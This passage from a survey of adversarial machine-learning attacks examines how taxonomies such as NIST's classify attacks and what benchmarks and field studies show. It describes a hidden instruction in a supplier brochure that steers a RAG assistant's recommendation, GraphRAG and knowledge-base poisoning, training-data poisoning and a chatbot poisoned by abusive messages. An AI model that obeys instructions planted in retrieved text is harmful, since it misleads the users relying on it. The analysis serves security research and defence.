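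Model poisoning follows the opposite rule and has three separate numbers. The report also has smaller inconsistencies. The index lists .018 as "prompt injection", but the body uses that number for all direct prompting attacks, which include prompt injection. The body also uses two numbers, .016 and .017, that the index leaves out. The report's diagram appears to place indirect prompt injection under misuse as well, which would make four goals instead of three.

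Misuse also overlaps with NIST's broad definition of integrity. If a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse certain requests, anyone who gets it to comply has also made it fail its intended objectives.

### An instruction hidden in a document

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the user's question. In symbols,

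$$z = R(x, K), \qquad y = f_\theta(x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $K$ the collection, $R$ the search, $z$ the retrieved passages and $y$ the answer. Suppose a company's assistant compares suppliers, and one supplier's brochure contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend that supplier. The supplier has changed $K$. The user's question is genuine, and the parameters $\theta$ are the same as before.

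This attack resembles evasion because the model is already trained and the brochure is part of its input. But nobody has asked the assistant to classify the brochure, which has no true label to preserve. It is also unclear what a budget of allowed changes would limit, since the supplier wrote the whole document.

The hidden line also resembles poisoning, since the attacker plants it once and it can affect the answers to many people's later questions, but the supplier hasn't interfered with the model's training. If the company discovers the attack, deleting the brochure prevents the assistant from retrieving it again, whereas deleting a poisoned training example has no effect on a model until its operator retrains it.

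NIST gives indirect prompt injection its own class, so the attack doesn't have to fit into either category. Yet Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning" as one of its techniques, which includes planting false statements that contain no instructions. Injected instructions and false statements need different defenses. One defense they describe removes instructions from third-party material, which might remove the hidden line in the brochure but would leave a false price in place.

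### Poisoning a graph through its text

GraphRAG systems first use a language model to turn the documents into a graph of entities and relations, then retrieve parts of the graph to answer questions. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who knows which questions to target and can add text to the documents, but can't see the original documents, the graph or the system's internal workings. The study used about 300 questions in each of four subject areas, and each question required combining several facts.

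The researchers first tried PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants a separate false answer for each question. It worked less well on GraphRAG than on ordinary RAG. The language model sometimes dropped the false claim while building the graph, and the search favoured entities with many connections, while a newly invented entity has few.

They then designed GragPoison, which plants false relations that several questions depend on. For example, questions about how to detect a piece of malware and how to stop it may both depend on which technique the malware uses, so one false relation can make both answers wrong. The attacker also adds supporting relations to make the false one more prominent. The table shows the percentage of targeted questions that the systems answered wrongly.

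| Subject | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

GragPoison needed 68% to 84% as much text per question as PoisonedRAG, and neither attack affected the answers to other questions. The success rates count every wrong answer, so they may include questions the systems would have got wrong anyway. *KEPo* (2026), which presents another attack on GraphRAG, also found that conventional attacks performed poorly on it.

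The attacker in these studies writes text, which causes harm through the graph that a language model builds from it. In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, the documents are the problem space and the graph is the feature space. Liang and colleagues point out that earlier attackers on graphs knew the structure and changed it directly, while theirs has to guess the structure from the questions. A budget of changed edges would not describe what this attacker can do. Both studies call their attacks poisoning, although the language model's parameters never change. NIST's nearest class is indirect prompt injection, but the planted text consists of false facts rather than instructions.

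Other attackers alter existing documents instead of adding new text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes two attacks that change a few words in the source text. One produced the attacker's chosen answers more than 93% of the time. The other broke up the graph as a whole and cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text.

### Attacks that leave every prediction correct

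*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) traces energy-latency attacks to "sponge examples", inputs designed to take a lot of energy or time to process without changing the predicted class. The original experiments increased the energy use and response time of language-processing models about 30-fold. A single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

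The Berkeley group's game between attacker and defender doesn't include this harm, because its cost function $C(x, f(x), y)$ depends only on the input, the prediction and the true label. Suppose a model processes 1,000 inputs using one unit of computation each, and an attacker replaces ten of them with inputs that use 30 units each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,290 units, but if every prediction is still correct, the defender has no loss in the game. The defender would have to add a separate term for computation to the cost function.

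NIST's availability heading suits these attacks if they make other users wait. But the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) also describes attacks that gradually raise energy costs over a long period. If users still get answers on time and only the operator's electricity bill goes up, nobody has lost access to the service.

These attacks can also happen either during training or after it. A sponge example needs only query access to a deployed model, but *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an attacker who tampers with training, for example when a company outsources it, so that the model uses more energy on every input. A later method, SkipSponge, directly changes the parameters of a finished model. The harm is the same in all three cases, but limiting queries would help only against the first.

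*Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests stopping any computation that exceeds a set limit on time or energy and returning an error. This protects other users from an occasional sponge example. But sponge poisoning makes ordinary inputs use more time or energy too, so a strict limit could cut off honest users and turn an attack that wastes resources into one that causes a loss of availability.

### Poisoning that exposes training data

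*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) filled one of the gaps in Biggio and Roli's table with a privacy attack through training data. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker adds mislabeled copies of the record to the training set, waits for the victim to train the model, and then queries it.

The mislabelled copies make the original an outlier, so its presence in the training data has a large effect on the model. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help the attacker, because the model would then learn the right answer whether or not the original was present. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% with or without the picture in the training data. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% with the picture and at most 2.4% without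 it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the picture was in the training data.

An attacker can learn with certainty whether a record is in the training data of a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest training examples. The attacker adds to the training data two copies of the record with the right label, two with the wrong label, and a slightly altered fifth copy with the wrong label, then gets the classifier's prediction for the record. If the original is in the training data, the five nearest examples are the original and the four exact copies, and the right label wins by three votes to two. Otherwise the altered copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins.

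Neural networks are less predictable, but poisoning still helped considerably:

| Attacker's aim and contribution | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise one training image, with 8 added copies | Training images recognised, at a 0.1% false alarm rate | 7% | 59% |
| Recover a secret six-digit number from a language model, with 64 added sentences | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |
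| Recognise any of another party's images, with half of all the training data | False alarm rate when recognising half of the training images | 24% | 3% |

The attack had the largest effect on the records that had been safest. For the 5% of images that were hardest to recognise without poisoning, four mislabelled copies raised the recognition rate from 0.1% to 43%.

This attacker uses poisoning to violate privacy. NIST's index for predictive AI has no poisoning class under privacy, though Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoning helped attackers infer general properties of the training data. A defender who treats the two threats separately could choose the wrong defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that a moderate limit on each example's loss during training greatly weakened the poisoning attack but hardly affected the ordinary privacy attack. They also warn that cryptography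 can't solve the problem when several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data, because an attacker can follow the protocol exactly and still contribute harmful data.

### One attack in support of another

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, tested combinations of four attacks on finished image classifiers. In each combination, one attack supports another at one of three stages: preparation, execution or evaluation of the results. The researchers used three model architectures and three image datasets. These are their results for one architecture, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset:

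| Supporting attack | Main attack | Stage | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | Preparation | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Execution | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | Execution | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Property inference | Membership inference | Evaluation | 63.1% | 66.9% |

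In the first combination, the attacker estimates how common an attribute is in the training data and uses the estimate to build a balanced dataset for the main attack. In the second, the attacker measures how much noise it takes to change the model's prediction for an image, as a further clue to whether the model was trained on that image. In the last, the attacker uses the estimated property to adjust the finished results and gains much less.

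An attacker who uses adversarial examples this way relies on an evasion method but does not care whether the model makes mistakes. The NIST index lists evasion only under integrity, so a defender who worries mainly about privacy might overlook it.

Liu and colleagues' three stages don't cover every combination of attacks. They exclude attacks on training, such as the one in *Truth Serum*. They also exclude model extraction, because it effectively turns a black-box model into a white-box one, so they don't cover sequences like the one in Microsoft's internal test, in which an extraction led to an evasion.

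### Where machine learning meets ordinary security

Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This keeps the subject manageable, but some attacks exploit both the machine learning and the platform it runs on.

One of their examples concerns training datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before a developer downloads it. This is data poisoning, but it begins with an ordinary purchase. The defense is also conventional. The publisher provides a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and the developer checks the downloads against it. An incident record that listed only "data poisoning" would omit the replacement of the content, which is the step this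 defense detects.

The boundary isn't entirely consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues include under model extraction attacks that work by measuring a computer's electromagnetic emissions or causing faults in its memory, though these methods have little to do with how a model learns from data.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) maps both kinds of threat together. The researchers collected 93 threats, 26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers, and added data on 854 code repositories. The most frequent weaknesses in machine-learning repositories were familiar ones, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. Crashing a model's server this way denies people the service, as an energy-latency attack can, but the NIST taxonomy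 includes only the energy-latency attack. The counts may be inexact because the researchers used a language model to extract threats from more than 300 articles.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to give such an attack several labels. The attack in *Truth Serum* could be labelled "poisoning" for its method and "membership inference" for its goal, so a defender could find it under either. But labels don't record the order of events. A reader can't tell from the labels "extraction" and "evasion" whether the attacker needed the copied model to fool the original. A sequence of steps like those in ATLAS would show this.

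Another repair is to write separate taxonomies for different types of system, as NIST does for predictive and generative AI. The generative taxonomy can then include resource control and misuse, which would be out of place in a taxonomy for spam filters. But one model can belong to both types. For example, a language model might assign topics to the papers in Cora by reading the abstracts of neighbouring papers. Its task is predictive, but an attacker could hide an instruction in a neighbour's abstract. This is indirect prompt injection, which has no entry in NIST's index for predictive AI.

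Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, take a different approach and score the risk of each attack to a particular system. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and one possible attacker. A prepared table links each attack to everything that affects its feasibility and to every kind of harm it could cause, so no attack has to fit a single class. The score for attack $a$ is

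$$S(a) = \min\big(10 \cdot L(a) \cdot I(a),\ 10\big)$$

where $I(a)$ is the impact and $L(a)$ the likelihood of success. If the attack is purely digital, the likelihood is its feasibility multiplied by its success rate in published experiments. With a feasibility of 0.6, a success rate of 90% and an impact of 0.9, the score is 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.9.

The published formula for impact appears to contain an error. It subtracts the severity of each harm from one and multiplies the results, so impact falls as the harms get worse, although according to the text it should rise. Subtracting the product from one would fix this. For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

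Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. One was an online shop's model for ranking product reviews, with an attacker who could post reviews. Evasion scored highest there at 5.98, followed by energy-latency attacks at 2.85 and model extraction at 2.68. Three experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems, but they had already seen its scores, which may have influenced their ratings.

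FRAME gives system owners an order of priority, whereas Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave each organisation to set its own. FRAME's scores are only as reliable as the published success rates they use. A language model extracted those rates from research papers, and its accuracy averaged 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Even a correctly copied rate can mislead. For example, a score based on TextFooler's original success rate on IMDB film reviews would be about six times as high as one based on its rate under Morris and colleagues' stricter limits.

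FRAME's method for updating a score after adding a defense is also doubtful. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the defended model, but the old score already includes a success rate. If a defense reduces the rate from 40% to 30%, the score should fall by a quarter, but FRAME reduces it by 70%. FRAME also scores attacks one at a time, so it has no score for an extraction attack that makes a later evasion attack easier.

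### Overlap in a common vocabulary

All of these repairs leave some classes overlapping, but it isn't clear that a taxonomy needs to avoid overlap. Vassilev and colleagues say they want to establish a common language, and that their terms are a starting point rather than an exhaustive list. People can use a term consistently even if it belongs under several headings. For example, two security teams that both write "NISTAML.015" know they both mean indirect prompt injection, whether the attacker wanted to steal data or spread false information.

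This is a good reason to list prompt injection four times under one number. The overlap causes trouble mainly when somebody counts attacks by heading or assumes that a defense tested against one goal will work against the others. It is a weaker reason to give model poisoning three numbers, because a search for the availability number (.011) will miss reports filed under the integrity number (.026), though the NIST report describes both in the same section. Separate numbers let a writer state the goal along with the technique, but by that reasoning prompt injection should have four numbers.

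## What benchmarks and observed attacks show about the classes

A shared name for a class of attacks helps people find reports about it, but judging the risk also requires knowing whether the attacks in the class are about equally effective and whether anyone uses them outside a laboratory. Experiments on graphs provide fairly clear evidence about effectiveness. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from phishing, spam and surveys of companies, and little of it concerns graphs.

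### One threat model, 453,000 experiments

Ngo and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark because earlier researchers had tested attacks on graphs under different conditions. The Nettack paper, for example, tested its attack on only one kind of GNN, and the PR-BCD paper didn't compare its attack with Nettack. The benchmark covers six graphs, six published attacks and a simple baseline. It took 453,461 training runs, of which about 354,500 were only for finding good settings for the models.

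All the attackers share the same gray-box threat model, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 80% for testing.
2. Train the victim on the clean graph with many different settings and keep the best version.
3. Pick 50 test nodes that this model classifies correctly. Ten have the most neighbours, ten have the fewest, ten have the widest margin between the true class and the best wrong class, ten have the narrowest margin, and ten are random.
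4. For each target separately, let the attacker change between one and five edges.
5. Check whether the existing model now gets the target wrong (evasion). Then retrain the model on the altered graph and check again (poisoning).

Ngo and colleagues used five random splits with three runs each, which gives 750 attempts for each combination of attack, budget and victim on most of the graphs.

When it changed one edge, Nettack succeeded on an average of 27.76% of targets in evasion and 32.48% in poisoning across three homophilic graphs and four kinds of undefended GNN. The difference is 4.72 percentage points, a relative increase of 17%, though the paper calls the 4.72 figure the relative increase.

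Some of this gain may come from the retraining rather than the attack. One trained model classifies all 50 targets correctly at the start, but ten of them by its narrowest margins. If a second model trained on the clean graph got two of those ten wrong, poisoning would appear to succeed on 4% of targets even without an attack. The benchmark's algorithm does not retrain on the clean graph to measure this effect.

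Nettack succeeded more often in poisoning than in evasion against undefended models, but less often against defended ones. On average, defenses cut its success rate from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning and from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion.

### The graph changes the ranking

Nettack was the best attack on one graph but not among the best on another, which suggests that goal, knowledge and capability alone do not determine how well an attack works. The table gives each attack's success rate against a GCN for evasion with one changed edge, and its average rank among the seven attacks over all the undefended models and budgets, where 1 is best.

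| Attack | Success on Cora | Success on Squirrel | Average rank, homophilic graphs | Average rank, heterophilic graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2% | 24.9% | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack and FGA have the same goal, knowledge and budget, but when each could change only one edge, FGA fooled a model of Squirrel, the network of Wikipedia pages, on most targets and Nettack on few. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the model seem nearly immune to one-edge attacks.

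It is less certain that homophily is the cause. The benchmark has only two heterophilic graphs, and they differ from the citation networks in other ways. By the benchmark's counts, Squirrel has more than 20 times as many edges per node as Cora. Results on the heterophilic graphs also varied a lot. The baseline's 24.9% has a standard deviation of 33 points, so its average rank on these graphs may not mean much.

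The attack budget also affects which kind of graph appears more vulnerable. With one changed edge, attacks on undefended models succeeded more often on heterophilic graphs (34.0% on average) than on homophilic ones (27.8%). With five changed edges, they succeeded more often on homophilic graphs (52.2%) than on heterophilic ones (46.9%). A study that used only one budget could therefore reach either conclusion.

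### Which nodes, and which victim

Nodes with many neighbours were hard to attack. Their misclassification rates under poisoning ranged from 5% to 28%, even though the models had no defense. Most earlier researchers used Nettack's method of choosing 40 targets: ten with the widest margin, ten with the narrowest and 20 at random. In a sparse graph such as Cora, this method selects few nodes with many neighbours.

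The same attack can have different reported success rates depending on which nodes are chosen as targets. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of high-degree nodes and 50% of all others. Its success rate is 50% on a sample with no high-degree nodes, 42% on a sample like the benchmark's, where ten of the 50 nodes are high-degree, and 10% on a sample of only high-degree nodes. Graph researchers would call the attack "targeted" in all three cases.

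The low rates for high-degree nodes also depend on the limit of five edges. When Zügner and colleagues let Nettack change two more edges than the target had neighbours, it succeeded against nearly every node with at least 100 neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to fool a model about one node is usually proportional to the node's degree. Well-connected nodes can therefore be attacked, but with more changes. For a fraudster who pays for each fake account or link, a fixed limit seems a better model than one that grows with the target's degree, because accounts and links cost the same however popular the target is.

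Attack success also depended on whether the victim model had been tuned. Many researchers attack a model with fixed settings, but an operator would normally tune it before use. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning the model changed the poisoning success rate of SGA, an attack that works on a small part of the graph around the target, by an average of 15 percentage points against one GNN. Tuned models were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on PubMed.

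The usual axes of goal, knowledge and capability describe the attacker, so they have no place for homophily, the target's degree or the victim's settings, which describe what is under attack. The axes can record some of the other causes if researchers specify them carefully. PR-BCD, for instance, used a GCN as its surrogate. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the victim was also a GCN, but in evasion attacks on the other three architectures it no longer outperformed even FGA. Biggio and Roli's notation separates an attacker who knows the victim's architecture from one who has to guess it, while the label "gray-box" covers both.

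### A baseline that knows nothing about the model

The benchmark's baseline, L¹D-RND, chooses edges based on the degrees and features of the nodes they would join, without using gradients or a surrogate model. On homophilic graphs without defenses, it had the worst average rank of the seven methods.

When the victim models had defenses, this baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. If all seven attacks were equally good, each would have the highest rate in six or seven settings. One plausible reason is that the published attacks prepare their changes on an undefended surrogate, so they may use their budget on edges that the defense then filters out.

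The margins were often small, though. Against GNNGuard, a defense that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, all seven methods succeeded on 6.3% to 8.4% of targets in Cora with one edge, and most of the standard deviations were between three and five percentage points. On PubMed the baseline reached 6.5% and the best published attack 4.3%, again with a wide spread. The published attacks had little or no advantage over the baseline, but that is not enough to call the baseline a good attack.

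GNNGuard was the most effective defense on the homophilic graphs. It held the average success rate of attacks that changed one edge to 5.0% in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning. On Chameleon, another network of Wikipedia pages, it held every attack's success rate to exactly 0%, but only because it had deleted all the edges in the graph, so changing them could not affect a prediction. An operator could get the same protection by using a model that ignores the graph, so reports of a zero success rate need to include the model's accuracy on clean data.

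Graph size limits which attacks are practical. On the network of 169,343 papers, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within 120 hours. SGA was clearly the best of the three, with a 36.7% success rate against a GCN in evasion attacks with a budget of one edge. Against GraphSAGE, the baseline did better than PR-BCD at every evasion budget from two to five edges.

### Attackers who know the defense

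An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. Ngo and colleagues tried a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. They left out attacks designed to get around a defense's main mechanism, because they wanted to study attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods.

Mujkanovic and colleagues studied those attacks in 2023. They sorted 49 published defenses into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the range of methods. They then designed attacks against each defense, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model and data. They tested attacks on single nodes and on the whole test set, using both evasion and poisoning.

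One of the seven defenses, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most isolated false edges. Nettack does poorly against it because it uses its budget on edges that don't survive. The adaptive attacker weights each possible edge by how well it fits the main patterns, then looks for harmful edges among those that will survive. Links to high-degree nodes were especially useful. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML pushed the defended model's accuracy below 24%.

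To compare defenses without picking one budget, the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores the edges:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the plain network's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$, the operator would get higher accuracy by ignoring the graph and using the plain network. They then rescaled the result so that 100% means perfect accuracy.

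Suppose a defended model starts at 84% accuracy and the plain network scores 60%. If an ordinary attack steadily lowers the model's accuracy to 60% by changing 10% of the edges, the area before rescaling is ½ × 24 × 10 = 120. If an adaptive attack does the same by changing only 6% of the edges, the area is 72, which is 40% smaller.

Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under attacks prepared on an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an ordinary GCN with well-chosen settings, and most of the others were only slightly better. A first working version of the attack took about half an hour to develop for one defense and three days for SVD-GCN.

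The two studies measured different things:

| | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the defense? | Yes, completely | No, apart from one variant of PR-BCD |
| Budget for a single node | Up to twice its number of neighbours | One to five edges |
| Graphs in the main tests | Two citation networks | Three citation networks, two Wikipedia networks and one larger citation network |
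| Main result for defenses | Robustness 40% lower than ordinary attacks suggest | Large falls in success, to about 5% for GNNGuard with one edge |

GNNGuard and GRAND, the two best defenses on the benchmark's homophilic graphs, were both among the seven tested in the 2023 study. In that study, GRAND kept some of its advantage in some settings, and attackers did unusually well against both defenses by deleting edges. The benchmark's 5% is a reasonable estimate of how GNNGuard does against an attacker who hasn't taken the defense into account. It doesn't rebut the 2023 study's findings, because the benchmark doesn't include the attacks that broke these defenses.

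Knowledge of the defense could count as knowledge of the learning algorithm, which is part of the usual knowledge axis, but researchers often don't state whether the attacker has it. Ngo and colleagues call an attacker with the training data and labels "gray-box" whether or not the attacker also knows how the GNNGuard defense works.

### What phishers do to a detector

Both studies assume an attacker who computes something, whereas Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied what attackers actually do in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the more than 1,600 reports then in the AI Incident Database and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The search was a crude test because people may describe an incident in other words, so they also examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector.

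The detector uses several image classifiers to check, for example, whether a web page shows a known company's logo. It sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most targeted domains, it flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots and set aside possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages they reviewed had been flagged for innocent reasons, such as a new logo.

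They then worked out what the phishers had done to the 100 pages. Some pages used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
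| Disguised the login text, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text in images, and none of them requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the attackers used no gradients without asking them.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. If an optimised attack had made the detector confidently accept a phishing page, nobody would have sent that page to an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly successful, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. It also covers only one company's detector in one month of 2022. The researchers' argument is partly about cost, so it could stop holding if optimised attacks became much cheaper to build.

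*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both report that there is no known case of a real attacker using gradients, but these are not independent findings, because both papers rely on work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The 2026 paper also gives its own reasons to expect few such cases. Outsiders can't see an intrusion detector's gradients and normally can't query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another.

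A blurred logo and an attack that sends thousands of optimised queries both count as black-box evasion and would share a number in the NIST index. But better software for reading text might stop the blurred logo, while a limit on queries might stop the other attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that security staff use "evasion" to mean getting something harmful past a detector by any method, including a backdoor planted during training, which researchers would classify as poisoning. The paper recommends using "evasion" only for the attacker's goal. This would remove one confusion but would conflict with the NIST taxonomy and most of the literature.

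### Systems with many parts

The detector's victims in research are usually single models. Facebook's system for stopping spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers:

- Automation: is a script or bot doing this?
- Access: is the account fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave like a normal user, for instance in how it interacts with the social network?
- Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

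Most research on adversarial content concerns models in the application layer. A spammer must also get past the other three layers, and the automation layer makes it hard to send the rapid series of queries that many black-box attacks need. A blocked spammer usually can't find out which layer was responsible. The system may also vary its response to the same post, by removing it, asking the poster to prove they are human, or waiting to see what happens. So the spammer may not learn even the predicted class, which is the least informative answer in Suya and colleagues' taxonomy.

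Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached similar conclusions after testing deployed systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even with full access to the software and the models' parameters, they seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs, which would require more effort from attackers without making any model more robust.

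A layered system can still be attacked, sometimes without causing the model to make a wrong prediction. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers projected a human figure onto a road and real self-driving cars stopped. The researchers count this response as correct because the developers had programmed the cars to stop for anything shaped like a person. The usual categories of evasion don't fit this attack well because they all assume a wrong prediction.

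A competition from 2021 shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 combinations:

| Final place | Queries | Time until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not stated, but probably little human effort |

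The team in second place used 343 queries. The winners used the fewest, which is the usual measure of an attacker's effort. But they needed expert knowledge of web pages and much more time than the person in third place, although they spent part of that time waiting to see how others did. A criminal might well prefer the automated attack with 9,982 queries. Ranking these attackers by queries alone would give almost the opposite order from ranking them by working hours.

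### What outsiders can reach

Another way to check threat models is to ask companies what an outsider could do to their systems. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They asked each person about one project and compared the answers with the access that published attacks need.

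| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the deployed model's inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, but not the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
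| Property inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible in at least one case, but the amount of access varied widely. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% allowed no access. A quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of these questions, so the true shares may be higher.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. Of 16 poisoning studies in a survey they used for comparison, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Few companies reported that outsiders could influence a share of their data in that range. Typically, either none of the data came from public sources or a large part did.

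The 6.6% figure for poisoning probably understates the danger, because an attacker can also alter data at its source. Among respondents who said outsiders could not touch their training data, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% further trained somebody else's model, which an attacker could also have altered.

The black-box evasion attacks they reviewed would fit more systems than their comparison of query ranges suggests. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. But systems with a higher limit, or no limit, also allow that many queries. The higher categories add up to about 24% of respondents, all of whom allowed at least 1,000 queries.

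The survey measures opportunities for attack but not how often attackers use them, and its accuracy depends on respondents knowing who has access to their systems. Most respondents worked in Europe or North America. They answered in 2023, so the figures may be out of date for companies that have since added language models to their products.

### What practitioners worry about

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 industry professionals and had 15 students try two security exercises. In one, the students had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify orders for a certain cookie.

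Five of the 12 professionals said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had experience with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone might attack one, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. This contrasts with the survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which far more companies exposed their models' inputs than their training data, but a sample of eight people is only suggestive.

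The study also reports that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The evidence is weak, because the researchers ran six tests on 12 people and only one result would remain significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. That result is for work experience in privacy, which the paper's text says is not correlated with concern, although its table shows that it is.

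After the exercises, more of the students agreed that machine learning and security are related. Neither group provides evidence about how attackers behave, and Kakkad and colleagues treat the survey as exploratory.

One real attack targeted a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, it trained on them, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. This kind of poisoning doesn't require a surrogate model or solving an optimisation problem, whereas the attacker in threat models for graph poisoning usually solves or approximates a two-level optimisation problem.

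### Fraud on real graphs

Documented attacks on deployed GNNs are hard to find, but this doesn't show that they are rare. Platforms have little reason to disclose successful frauds, and a convincing case would need records of what the attacker changed and what the model predicted before and after, as well as some sign that the attacker intended to influence the model.

Attackers do have the kinds of access that graph researchers assume. Apruzzese and colleagues report that fake or compromised accounts are behind most malicious activity on Facebook. A fake account is an injected node, and a compromised one gives an attacker control of an existing node and its edges. But we lack evidence that the people who run these accounts choose their links to mislead a GNN.

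*Grad* (2025) comes closest to making that claim. It says that organised fraudsters on payment platforms now tailor their camouflage to the platforms' detection methods, which leaves only a faint signal of fraud. This description deserves some weight because it comes from people who build fraud detectors. But the camouflage may be aimed at the platform's rules and human investigators as much as at a graph model. A fraudster who makes many small payments to honest shops would look more ordinary to all three.

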